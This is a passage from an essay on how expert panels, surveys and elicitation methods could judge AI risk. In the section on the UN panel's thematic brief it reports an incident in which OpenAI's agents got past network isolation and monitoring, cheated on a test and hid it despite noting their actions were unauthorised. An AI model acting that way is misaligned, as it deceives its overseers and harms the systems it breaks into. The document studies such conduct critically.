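The FDA often has to decide whether to approve a drug when the evidence is ambiguous, and it can consult an advisory committee of outside experts first. The company and the agency's reviewers publish their analyses and present them at a public meeting, where patients and others can also speak. The FDA then asks the committee specific questions. Members vote simultaneously, so nobody can follow the majority, and each explains their vote for the record. This is close to the kind of hearing Weinberg wanted for trans-scientific questions.

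The votes don't bind the FDA. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues found that the agency acted in line with 88% of committee votes from 2010 to 2021. It approved the product after 97% of favourable votes but withheld approval after only 67% of unfavourable ones. An earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in 22% of cases from 2008 to 2015, so the exact rate depends on which votes one counts.

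The best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, when a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug the following June on a different basis, its effect on protein deposits in the brain. Three committee members resigned. The committee's advice did not stop the approval, but everyone could see that the FDA had acted against it and which question they had disagreed on.

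No agency is required to put such a question about AI to anyone. Even the FDA consults its advisory committees less often than it used to. By Daval's count, they discussed 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 and 6% of those approved in 2021.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. The British government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

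A team of researchers writes the report under Bengio's direction. Its listed contributors come from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, and include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of a separate advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. Governments therefore influence who gives advice, but the writers have full discretion over the content, so governments can't strike out a sentence as they can in an IPCC summary.

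Panels still can't rely on peer review alone, since much AI research first appears as a preprint or a company document. The IPCC also accepts some unreviewed sources, and one of them led to a serious error. Its 2007 report repeated a claim from a report by the campaign group WWF that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was badly wrong, and it stayed in the IPCC report even though reviewers had questioned it.

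The 2026 edition describes disagreement in prose, without a fixed scale like the IPCC's. It reports that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given their severity. On jobs, it notes that some economists expect new work to replace the work AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages. These descriptions are honest, but a reader can't tell whether a minority view belongs to a third of the field or to two people, or whether the camps disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

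The writers have handled the need for speed better. They published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, so that governments did not have to rely on the January edition for a year.

### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that more than 2,600 people answered the open call for members and that the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. They come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, but the choice was still political. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints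 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The IPCC's member states decide its rules of procedure, including how it prepares reports and handles conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN's members couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution that left open the important question of how the panel would get such rules. They did limit the panel to non-military uses of AI, which the panel takes to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

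The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and lists questions on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These include whether AI's effect on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy, and how much AI raises the danger of an intentionally created pandemic.

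### The critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, made two complaints that bear on the whole idea of a panel. (Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating it.)

Tucker and colleagues object that the report smooths over disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document consensus and disagreement, but the report presents a "broad consensus" of all 40 members without identifying who dissented from what. Tucker and colleagues slightly misquote the panel's disclaimer as saying that no member endorsed every point. The panel wrote that no member is *expected* to endorse every point, which is a standard precaution and doesn't prove that anybody disagreed.

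The panel did report some conflicting findings, such as a decline of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in AI-exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. But the critics are right that readers can't see the disagreements within the panel, and the wording sometimes hides how little evidence there is. For example, the panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for biological agents, and then that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. IPCC authors would have had to attach a confidence level to the first statement, probably low or medium after the 2025 trial.

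Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel for basing its claims about AI's progress heavily on what they call developer-produced and "developer-adjacent" evidence, even though the panel itself warns that developers largely design their own safety tests. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months.

The criticism is partly unfair, because METR, which isn't a developer, pioneered that measure. The word "adjacent" is harder to dismiss, because the panel illustrates progress with FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose development OpenAI paid for. The best score on that test rose from 19% to 88% in little more than a year. OpenAI's funding doesn't make the scores false, and the panel could hardly describe frontier AI without such evidence, but it could have labelled each finding by who produced the data and who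 had checked it.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its deliberation records and its method, including how it defines consensus and handles minority positions. Where members disagree, they want it to explain the competing positions and how strong the evidence is for each. They would also separate the panel's work more firmly from the UN office that coordinates its secretariat.

The panel doesn't seem to have answered them directly. Its September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), does address one of their questions, whether governments can alter the findings. The panel says its findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work. The release doesn't explain how 40 people settle a disagreement, or address the funding ties that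 Ahmed alleged a few days later in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026).

Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), thought the panel was too lenient on developers. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", while the panel's definition leaves out humans and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Forty experts can agree on a neutral-sounding definition without noticing that it favours one side of an argument.

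### The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel can also issue short "thematic briefs", and it used the first to assess the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It published the brief on 21 September, 26 days after METR and Redwood's investigators reported. That was fast for a body of 40 people, though the panel labelled the text "advance unedited".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathered no evidence of its own for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The paper lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, the outside investigation and wider research. The investigators had worked from records that OpenAI let them see, so two of these sources depended on information from OpenAI. If OpenAI's records were incomplete, the panel had little chance of finding out.

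The panel concluded that the agents had pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on a test and conceal it. It argued that this kind of failure differs from an ordinary mistake. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, making a system more capable can reduce errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but may help a system with the wrong goal pursue it more effectively. The panel also found that several safeguards, including network isolation and monitoring, had failed together.

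The brief tries to separate what has happened from what might happen next. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It examines how the same mechanisms might produce worse outcomes in more capable agents, but declines to estimate how likely such outcomes are or when they might occur. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that people will stay in control. The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations.

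This is a good way to write about a danger that nobody can quantify. However, separating findings from projections leaves out a kind of statement between the two:

| Kind of statement | Example from the brief | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of events | The agents got past network restrictions and into parts of both companies' systems | Logs that turn out to be wrong or incomplete |
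| Interpretation | The agents pursued a goal of their own and knew it was unauthorised | A better explanation of the same messages |
| Projection | More capable agents may get around safeguards designed today | Safeguards that keep working as agents improve |

The panel treated the interpretation as a finding. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) quotes the panel's reason for calling the agents' conduct malicious: the agents identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and the record shows that they carried them out anyway and tried to hide them. This judgment assumes that the written reasoning is a fair guide to what produced the behaviour.

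Three of the July critics reject that assumption. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the messages only reflect what text is plausible given the training data and the situation. In their view, the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because OpenAI gave it a fixed goal and weakly enforced rules. They think the brief treats a company's poor security as a mystery about machines, when ordinary legal liability would be reason enough to act.

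The panel had anticipated some of this, explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, and that the behaviour followed from the company's choices. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel forgot its own caution when it wrote that agents "willingly" gave up a reward to benefit the group. They have a point about that word. But their claim that models are well known to lack intentions is about as contested as the claim they object to. And a monitoring system that misses hidden activity has failed whether or not the agents meant to hide it.

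The press release was less restrained than the brief, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with the wider research behind it. The panel also acknowledged that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity, which is much of what its critics were saying. The brief would have been more useful if it had set out both explanations and described the evidence that would distinguish them. For example, investigators could rerun the test with the same goal and properly enforced rules, and see whether the agents still looked for a way out.

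### The EU's scientific panel

The UN panel can't make companies give it anything, but the European Union has a panel with a way to do so. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the European Commission invited applications in 2025 for up to 60 places. The Commission chooses members for their expertise and can renew their two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI developers.

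The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can issue a *qualified alert* on its own initiative. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. The panel has to give its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model and, in the end, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its work.

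Unlike an FDA committee, which has to wait for the agency's question, this panel can issue an alert on its own initiative, though the Commission still decides what to do. The Commission could only start enforcing these rules in August 2026, and the panel doesn't seem to have issued a public alert so far. The Act also deals mainly with models that a company puts on the European market, so an alert about a model that a developer uses only internally would have a weaker legal basis, and the panel's members would first have to find out about the risk.

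## Who counts as an expert, and how to weigh experts who disagree

The European Commission chooses the members of its scientific panel for their expertise, but people mean different things by expertise on AI. Those who want AI claims to meet ordinary scientific standards want referees who have published on the methods used. Those who put the burden of proof on developers want safety engineers, plus someone assigned to attack the developers' argument. Supporters of outside evaluators want people who have tested many models. Supporters of panels also want economists and virologists who have never trained a model.

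Who counts as an expert matters because the candidates disagree so much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, with another computer scientist, Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Averaging their estimates gives about 50%, which neither of them believes.

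### Goldman's five signs

A minister who has to choose between two such people can't redo their work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone in that position can still have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He thinks so, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how each responds to the other's
2. whether other experts agree
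3. what people qualified to judge the experts think of them, including the degrees and posts they have awarded them
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices usually can't check an expert's arguments directly, because judging many of the premises also takes expertise. But they can see whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of greater knowledge, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. The sign is even weaker on AI risk, because sceptics often point out what existing models can't do while safety researchers describe what later ones might do, so neither side has failed to answer the other.

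Agreement among experts seems more promising, but Goldman shows that numbers can mislead. Let H be a claim, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The odds on H should then change by this factor:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false) × P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

Suppose a biologist would call a model dangerous 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and 40% of the time if it weren't. If she calls it dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous double, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 67%. If a second biologist repeats whatever she says, his agreement adds nothing, because he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. But if he checks her reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the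 novice should move to 75%.

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures are stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but weaker than the same number of independent investigations, because many of the signatories had read the same few authors and talked to each other. Sceptics may also have borrowed their views from colleagues they admire. A novice who wanted to compare the number of experts on each side would have to find out how each person reached their view, which is much harder than reading a list of names.

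Credentials don't distinguish the two sides of the debate over AI's dangers either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, and LeCun dismisses the idea. Considering experts' interests helps in choosing between them only when one has a stake and the other doesn't, which is unusual in AI.

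Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can work that out now, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. People who are repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. Many predictions about AI can be checked in the same way, such as how well models will score on a given test in three years. Predictions of catastrophe are harder to judge this way, because somebody who says that none will happen looks right every year until one does, and somebody who expects one by 2100 can't look right yet.

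*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem as Goldman framed it, though it calls the obvious alternative, in which novices assess the issue themselves, extremely unpromising.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Goldman's novice at least knows who the rival experts are. Officials sometimes fail to notice that they are talking to one.

In May 1986, thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, where farmers graze sheep on open land. The government first said there was no danger, but in June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks seemed long enough. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days. Some Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500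 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. A lamb at that level would have met the limit in about a week if it had taken in no more caesium.

But the grass did take in more caesium. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills it stayed mobile, so the grass could absorb it and the sheep ate it again. The government extended the ban indefinitely in July, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012.

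The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which describes how scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would keep it out of the sheep. The scientists spread different amounts on separate plots, left other land untreated for comparison, and fenced the sheep in. The farmers told them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored this and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

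The experiment had a control group but still failed, because its designers didn't know enough about sheep. Someone could easily make the same mistake when testing an AI model, for instance by having volunteers do a laboratory task in a way that no working biologist would.

But the farmers knew about sheep and hills, not soil chemistry. People discovered the mistake about clay and peat separately over the next two years, as they looked for the reason contamination stayed high. Some farmers suspected that the caesium came from the nuclear plant at Sellafield, a few miles away. That was reasonable given the plant's history, but they couldn't determine from their knowledge of sheep whether it was true.

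Relations improved when farmers began helping to monitor their own flocks and discussing the readings with the scientists. According to Nisbet, the farmers came to trust a local research institute whose staff spoke plainly and admitted uncertainty. Even so, the farmers and others whom scientists consulted in 1997 about alternatives to the monitoring rejected many of the proposals, and the restrictions continued for another 15 years. A new risk assessment finally ended them. It put the dose to the people who would eat the most affected lamb at no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. The government needed the farmers' knowledge from the beginning, as well as people who could calculate a dose.

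### Collins and Evans on kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use Wynne's case to argue that the farmers were experts in the full sense. The two sociologists dislike the phrase "lay expertise", which suggests that anyone might have it. Few people know how hill sheep behave, and those who do learned it from long experience. Collins and Evans sort expertise by what it enables a person to do:

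- *Contributory expertise* is enough knowledge to add something to a subject, whether or not the person has a certificate. The farmers had this about sheep, and the government's scientists had it about radiation.
- *Interactional expertise* is enough knowledge to have a useful conversation with specialists, without being able to do their work. A review in American Scientist calls this being able to "talk the talk" but not "walk the walk". Its best example is Collins, who spent years studying physicists who look for gravitational waves and can discuss their field, but can't do their experiments or their mathematics.
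- *Referred expertise* comes from having contributed to one field and applying that experience in another. The manager of a large physics project may not be able to build any of its instruments, but knows what building one involves.

When two groups each know part of the answer, at least one of them must learn enough of the other's subject to combine the parts. In Cumbria, the scientists should have done this. Collins and Evans suggest that an intermediary, such as a scientist from Greenpeace, might have put the farmers' objections in terms the ministry would have taken seriously. SecureBio plays a similar role in AI, since its staff know enough about viruses and AI models to talk with both virologists and developers.

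Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. On a disputed technical question, the experts are the small group who have done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theories, and everyone else, including other scientists, counts as a citizen. Scientists a step removed from the research are often more certain than the people doing it, because they learn about it from simplified accounts. If this is right, a distinguished chemist's view on whether an AI model is hiding its abilities deserves little more weight than any other citizen's.

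Their scheme doesn't determine which fields contain real knowledge. Before asking who is an expert astronomer, somebody has to decide that astronomy counts and astrology doesn't, and Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to decide this. Disputes about AI risk are often about which fields count. Some machine learning researchers regard theories about uncontrollable future AI as speculation with no real subject matter, while many safety researchers regard them as central to the field. Collins and Evans offer only one hint, which is to ask whether a group's work is continuous with that of the recognised specialists. Safety researchers who run experiments on deception in real models easily pass this test, but it is less clear whether people who reason only about machines that don't exist yet do.

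### What each group knows

Machine learning researchers have contributory expertise in building and training models. They are the right people to ask whether a training method would work or whether a test score is sound. Most of them have never worked on a frontier model or studied how one might cause harm, so on those subjects they have referred expertise at best. Yampolskiy, quoted by Field, makes the same point by saying that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

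Safety researchers have done most of the experiments on evaluation awareness and on models that deceive their developers, so their views on those topics deserve the most weight. Nobody has contributory expertise on superintelligent AI, because there has been none to study. Safety researchers have thought about it for longer than others, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

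Biologists know what goes wrong in a laboratory and whether a model's advice would work, but they aren't necessarily good at predicting how fast models will improve or what people will manage to do with them. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, most biology experts thought that AI wouldn't match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but one of OpenAI's models had already done so by April 2025. Yet the subject experts and forecasters consulted about the 2025 virus trial overestimated how much AI would help novices.

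Skilled forecasters may know little about AI or biology. Their claim to expertise rests on their record of assigning sensible probabilities to events in many fields, including fields new to them.

People affected by AI may deserve a hearing because they have relevant knowledge or because they have a stake, and Collins and Evans want to keep these two claims separate. A clerk who uses an AI system every day knows how it fails in that office, and those failures won't be in any system card. Similarly, Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Someone without special knowledge who may lose a job to AI has a right to be heard on what the government should do, but that doesn't make them a good source on what the model can do.

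### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field surveyed 111 people to find out why AI experts disagree about risk. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to behave like an agent with drives of its own.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In all, 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but elsewhere in the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field suggests that some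 scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The survey also found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so there is less consensus than the first figure suggests. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention even if other people exaggerate it.

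Field's explanation has a serious rival, which is that worry leads people to read about AI safety rather than the other way round. A survey at a single moment can't tell these apart. His results give some reasons to doubt the first explanation:

- The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim of exaggeration was weak, at 0.23. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.
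- Not knowing a term isn't the same as not knowing the idea. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in machine learning. And 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.
- Field gave each participant one of four short texts to read, chosen at random. Three made a case for worrying about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely moved, and he couldn't establish that any text had an effect.

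The reading experiment is the best evidence of the three because Field assigned the texts at random. But each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so a full course on AI safety might still change minds.

The sample is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, perhaps because they were unusually interested in the subject or annoyed by it. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. The percentages may therefore be far from accurate for the field as a whole.

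### Larger surveys and the wording of questions

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast of those asked about *tasks* gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For other respondents, who were asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers ought to be close, but they are 69 years apart.

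Answers about catastrophe also depended on wording. Researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group answered the same question with a specific cause added, people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

The survey does show that concern about extreme outcomes isn't confined to a few activists. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. But "5%" and "2047" are quick answers to one form of a question, and quoting either as the considered view of the field treats it as a measurement. The dates also change quickly. Respondents a year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060 rather than 2047.

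### Experts and superforecasters

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a tournament in which subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions, made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate. They spent months trying to persuade each other, with prizes for persuading others, but the AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

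Some of the short-term questions have since been resolved, so they provide the kind of track record Goldman wanted. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

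The experts did better on AI, but four questions are too few to show that they are also right about extinction. All four also depended on the general pace of progress, so somebody who was too cautious about one would probably be too cautious about the rest. Over all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. The results do undermine a common argument, that policymakers should prefer superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because superforecasters have better records, since their record on AI was not better.

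### Cooke's method of weighting experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke turned the idea of a track record into a procedure. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that the experts answer two sets of questions. A decision depends on the *target* questions, and nobody knows their answers. The *calibration* questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will.

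For each question, experts give three numbers, called quantiles. They choose them so that, in their judgment, the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. An expert is well *calibrated* if, over many questions, the true values fall into these intervals close to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen.

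The score measures how far an expert's actual shares, s₁ to s₄, are from the expected ones. Aspinall (2013), in *expert elicitation procedure*, gives the formula:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

The mismatch measure I is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The organisers multiply it by 2n, where n is the number of questions. If the expert is well calibrated, 2nI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance.

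Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% quantile | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 4 |
| I | 0.044 | 1.363 |
| 2nI | 0.89 | 27.25 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.000005 |

Expert B was 90% sure that each answer lay in a certain range and was wrong eight times out of ten. B may know a great deal, but is far too confident. Expert A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because the number of true values in an interval must be a whole number.

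Experts could score fairly well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards precision. It compares how concentrated an expert's estimates are with a range wide enough to cover the whole group's answers. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. If A and B were equally precise and there were no cut-off, A would count about 160,000 times as much as B.

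Poor calibration is common even among specialists. Colson and Cooke report on 33 applications of Cooke's method between 2006 and 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compares the method with weighting all experts equally. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies, but they were tested on the same questions used to set them, which favours the method. When the researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and tested them on the others, Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33.

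### Whether calibration carries over to unprecedented events

These results concern calibration questions, whose answers can be looked up. The studies rarely show whether the weights also improved answers to the target questions, because organisers consult experts mainly when they can't get those answers another way.

This is a serious problem for AI risk. An organiser could ask experts to predict next year's test scores, the number of security incidents at AI companies, or the results of the next trial with novices. Someone who does well on these has shown good judgement about the near future of AI, but that doesn't mean they can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster involving models that nobody has built. They might not be able to, since accuracy on short-term questions in the forecasting tournament had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk.

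The formula also treats the calibration questions as independent, and questions about AI often aren't. If someone had asked ten questions about test scores in 2022, a forecaster who expected slower progress could have missed all ten for that one reason. The formula would count ten separate errors and give the forecaster almost no weight. A good set of questions would have to include some that don't depend on the pace of progress, such as questions about how companies or laboratory novices behave.

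Defenders of the method can reply that a bad score is informative even if a good one isn't. Experts who are wildly overconfident about their own field this year are unlikely to become careful when they turn to the end of the century. I would be inclined to use</br>

 the scores to rule people out rather than to pick a winner.

### The nuclear industry's SSHAC procedure

Nuclear engineers handle expert disagreement differently, using a method they developed for assessing earthquake risk. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that there are too few records to tell how often one will shake a given power plant. In the 1980s, two major studies of the same region reached very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) reported in 1997 that much of the difference came from how the studies had used their experts, not from the geology.

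One problem was that a single expert can dominate an average. If four experts put a probability at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 20%, the average is about 4%, almost entirely because of the fifth. Cooke would test that expert's calibration, while the committee wanted to know whether the expert's reasoning was defensible and how much support it would have among specialists who had seen all the evidence.

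The procedure that bears its name therefore doesn't look for the best expert or try to produce agreement. It aims to represent the centre, the body and the full range of technically defensible interpretations. The people involved have separate roles:

- *Resource experts* present data without arguing for a conclusion.
- *Proponents* argue for a particular model and defend it against challenges.
- *Evaluators* weigh all the models, including ones they dislike, and have to set aside their attachment to their own.
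- *Integrators* combine the defensible models into one distribution, giving each a weight and recording the reasons.
- *Peer reviewers* follow the project from the start and check both the science and the procedure.

An AI version might have LeCun and Bengio act as proponents and have other people evaluate their arguments. It would produce a spread of probabilities with the reasoning behind each part, so a reader could see whether a high estimate came from one person or from a widely shared model.

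The procedure has weaknesses too. Somebody has to decide which interpretations are defensible, and on AI risk that brings back the question Collins and Evans left open. Seismologists disagree about details but share a good deal of physics, whereas people who disagree about AI may not share even a rough model of how a catastrophe would happen. The weights are also judgements that nobody can check against events for a long time. The most thorough versions take years, and by then the models under discussion would be obsolete.

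### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could test some of these disagreements. Someone could test whether ignorance of safety research causes scepticism by randomly assigning a few hundred machine learning researchers to a serious course on AI safety or a course on another subject, and asking for their views before and several months after. If the safety course made no difference, Field's explanation would be doubtful. The course should include the best sceptical arguments, or a change of mind might only show that people tend to believe what they have just been taught.

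Organisers could also compare ways of combining experts' judgments. They could ask the same group questions about AI whose answers will be known within two years, then combine the replies using equal weights, Cooke's weights and SSHAC-style evaluators. They would need to publish all three forecasts in advance. After a few rounds, it should be clear which method does best on near-term questions, and whether biologists, safety researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight on each kind of question.

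The long-term dispute is much harder to settle. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. The best question they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

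## What a test can show about what a model can or cannot do

If METR saw a model copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, that one good demonstration would show that the model can do these things. Before concluding from a failure that the model can't, readers would need to know how many attempts the testers ran, what tools they gave the model, and whether it was trying to succeed. Most of the reassuring claims in system cards rest on failures of this kind.

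### What 60 failures show

Suppose a model fails all 60 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. Testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than about one time in 20.

A model that fails all 60 attempts at a task may still be able to do it, because the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is just under 5%. At that rate, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. As with rare side effects in drug trials, lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The attempts also have to be independent. If a software fault made a practice network impossible to break into, testers would learn no more from 60 failures on it than from one.

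Extra attempts don't help if the testers' method can't bring out the ability. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a model can do a task fairly reliably and that it can't do it at all. She also thinks that, if the model does have the ability, there is a 20% chance that the test won't bring it out. After 60 failures she should still give the model about a one in six chance of having the ability (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), and after 6,000 failures her estimate should be the same. But if better elicitation reduced the 20% to 2%, her estimate should drop to about 2%.

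Elicitation can greatly affect a model's test scores. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the cheap improvements they studied, such as giving a model tools or better prompts, raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations warns that small differences between prompts can produce large differences in scores, and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task.

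### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or personality directly, so they have long worried about the *construct validity* of their tests, meaning whether the tests measure the right thing. AI researchers have the same problem with concepts like "reasoning" and "safety". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure.

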